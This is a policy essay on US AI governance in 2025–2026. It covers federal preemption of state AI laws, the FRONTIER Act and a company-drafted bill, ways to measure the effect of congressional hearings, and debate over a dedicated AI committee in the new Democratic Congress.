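In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new preemption language by November. In December Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. EPIC's head, Alan Butler, argues that a president cannot abolish state laws. He is right, but events in Colorado and Utah suggest that lawsuits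 and letters can sometimes have much the same effect.

Obernolte and Trahan first proposed to freeze some state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and 203 legislators from 42 states opposed the freeze. The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of laws like SB 53. It would not affect state rules on children.

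On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would make the federal rules a floor, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in place. If Congress required incident reports within ten days, for example, the federal rule would override California's 15-day limit but not New York's 72-hour limit. A federal ceiling would override both. Deadlines are easy to compare, but courts might struggle to decide whether a law requiring audits is more protective than one requiring public safety plans.

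Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, wants one national standard. He notes that some state laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal data needed to do it, and that such conflicts cost small firms the most (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His complaint about conflicting duties is good. CCIA's estimate that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 is much weaker, because most of that sum is extra tax revenue the group assumes faster AI adoption would bring.

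Fiefia told the same panel that Congress should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. This is a sensible division, but it depends on Congress acting. If Congress doesn't act, three years without state rules could leave no binding rules in force.

Companies may also accept federal regulation in exchange for preemption of state laws. Anthropic said in June 2026 that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. In October it circulated a draft law that would override some state laws, including California's, and let the government block a model if a judge agreed that it posed an imminent risk above thresholds close to SB 53's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating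 AI to US lawmakers*.

### Do committees only talk about catastrophe?

Congress has passed one law on deepfakes and none on extinction, so its record on near-term harms differs from its record on catastrophic risks by a single law. Most warnings about near-term harm have also failed to become federal law. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) lists bipartisan bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI and personal data, all of which failed.

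The states contradict the conclusion more directly. Three passed laws aimed at frontier models, while Colorado retreated on discrimination. Three is far fewer than the 131 state AI laws that CCIA counted for 2025, but those 131 came from 1,134 bills, a success rate of about 12 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If states had considered 30 frontier-safety bills and passed three, the rate would be 10 percent. Nobody can say whether bills on catastrophic risk or bills on near-term harms pass at a higher rate without counting the failures on each side.

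How much a bill demands of AI developers seems to predict whether it becomes law better than the kind of harm it addresses does. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law, demanded almost nothing of them. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 but signed a law based on disclosure, New York dropped its ban on risky releases, and some chatbot laws exempt the biggest products. SB 243 is a partial exception because it lets injured users sue. This is a hypothesis based on very few laws, and the next Congress could easily pass some that contradict it.

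### How to find a hearing's effect

A hearing may contribute little to a law that follows it. Cruz had introduced his bill on intimate images before the Dallas hearing, and California had passed SB 243 before the parents testified in the Senate. Lieu and Moran acted two days after OpenAI's disclosure, with no hearing in between. Hickok and Rotenberg blame Schumer's closed forums for the failure of later bills because, they argue, the public never learned why those bills mattered. But Blumenthal and Hawley held their 2023 hearings in public, and their framework did not become law either.

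Public opinion was changing too. WPXI reported that in a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In an exit poll that November, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Hearings may have contributed to that concern. The breach and Jacob Coxon's resignation also did, as, presumably, did electricity bills.

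Researchers could start with dated drafts and staff correspondence. If a provision first appears after a witness proposes it, and no lobbyist suggested it earlier, the hearing is a plausible source. The same files would also show which text companies supplied.

Researchers could also estimate a hearing's effect by comparing members who attended with members who did not. Suppose support for a bill rises from 10 to 30 percent among those who attended, and from 10 to 22 percent among those who did not. Other events presumably raised support by 12 points in both groups, so the hearing added the other 8. However, interested members are more likely to attend, so a fairer comparison group would be members who missed the hearing because of a vote in another committee. Even this comparison would understate the effect if absent members watched clips of the testimony.

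### A committee for AI in the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado has proposed a select committee on AI. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland prefers a joint committee of both chambers. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* also recommends a joint committee, arguing that automated AI research is too urgent for Congress to wait.

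The case for a new committee is that Congress now divides AI work among several. Lieu's shutdown bill is before the Homeland Security Committee, while Obernolte's bill to protect AI whistleblowers, which Lieu cosponsors, went to Education and the Workforce. A dedicated committee could keep one staff of specialists and hear evidence on bias, agents and weapons together. Its members would have to decide how much time to give each subject, which no single committee has to do now.

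Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", and Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted details first, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Some incoming House chairs have lobbied against a select committee. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, had not ruled one out in October, and Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, has not taken a position (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

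Earlier special bodies have produced little law. Schumer's working group held nine forums and published a roadmap. A House task force of 24 members, led by Obernolte and Lieu, issued a report in December 2024, but its leaders did not introduce a bill until April 2026. That bill packages more than 20 earlier proposals, and no committee has marked it up. Neither body could send a bill to the floor. A select committee might have the same weakness, since the House select committee on China can investigate and recommend but must leave bills to standing committees. Unless the new panel gets power over legislation, it could add another round of hearings before those of the standing committees.

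House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by George Whitesides, Moran and Don Beyer, who asked "the Skynet question" in 2019. The caucus will help write bills and assess incidents quickly, but as a voluntary group it cannot compel anyone to testify.

Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee again, already has a plan that covers both catastrophic risks and near-term harms. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes federal standards and audits for catastrophic risks, and human oversight of decisions about jobs, health care and credit. If her committee can turn this plan into a bill, a new panel might only delay it.

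Democrats would still need Republican votes under either arrangement. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. If everyone voted, overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, and from January they will be able to subpoena the records without the president's signature.
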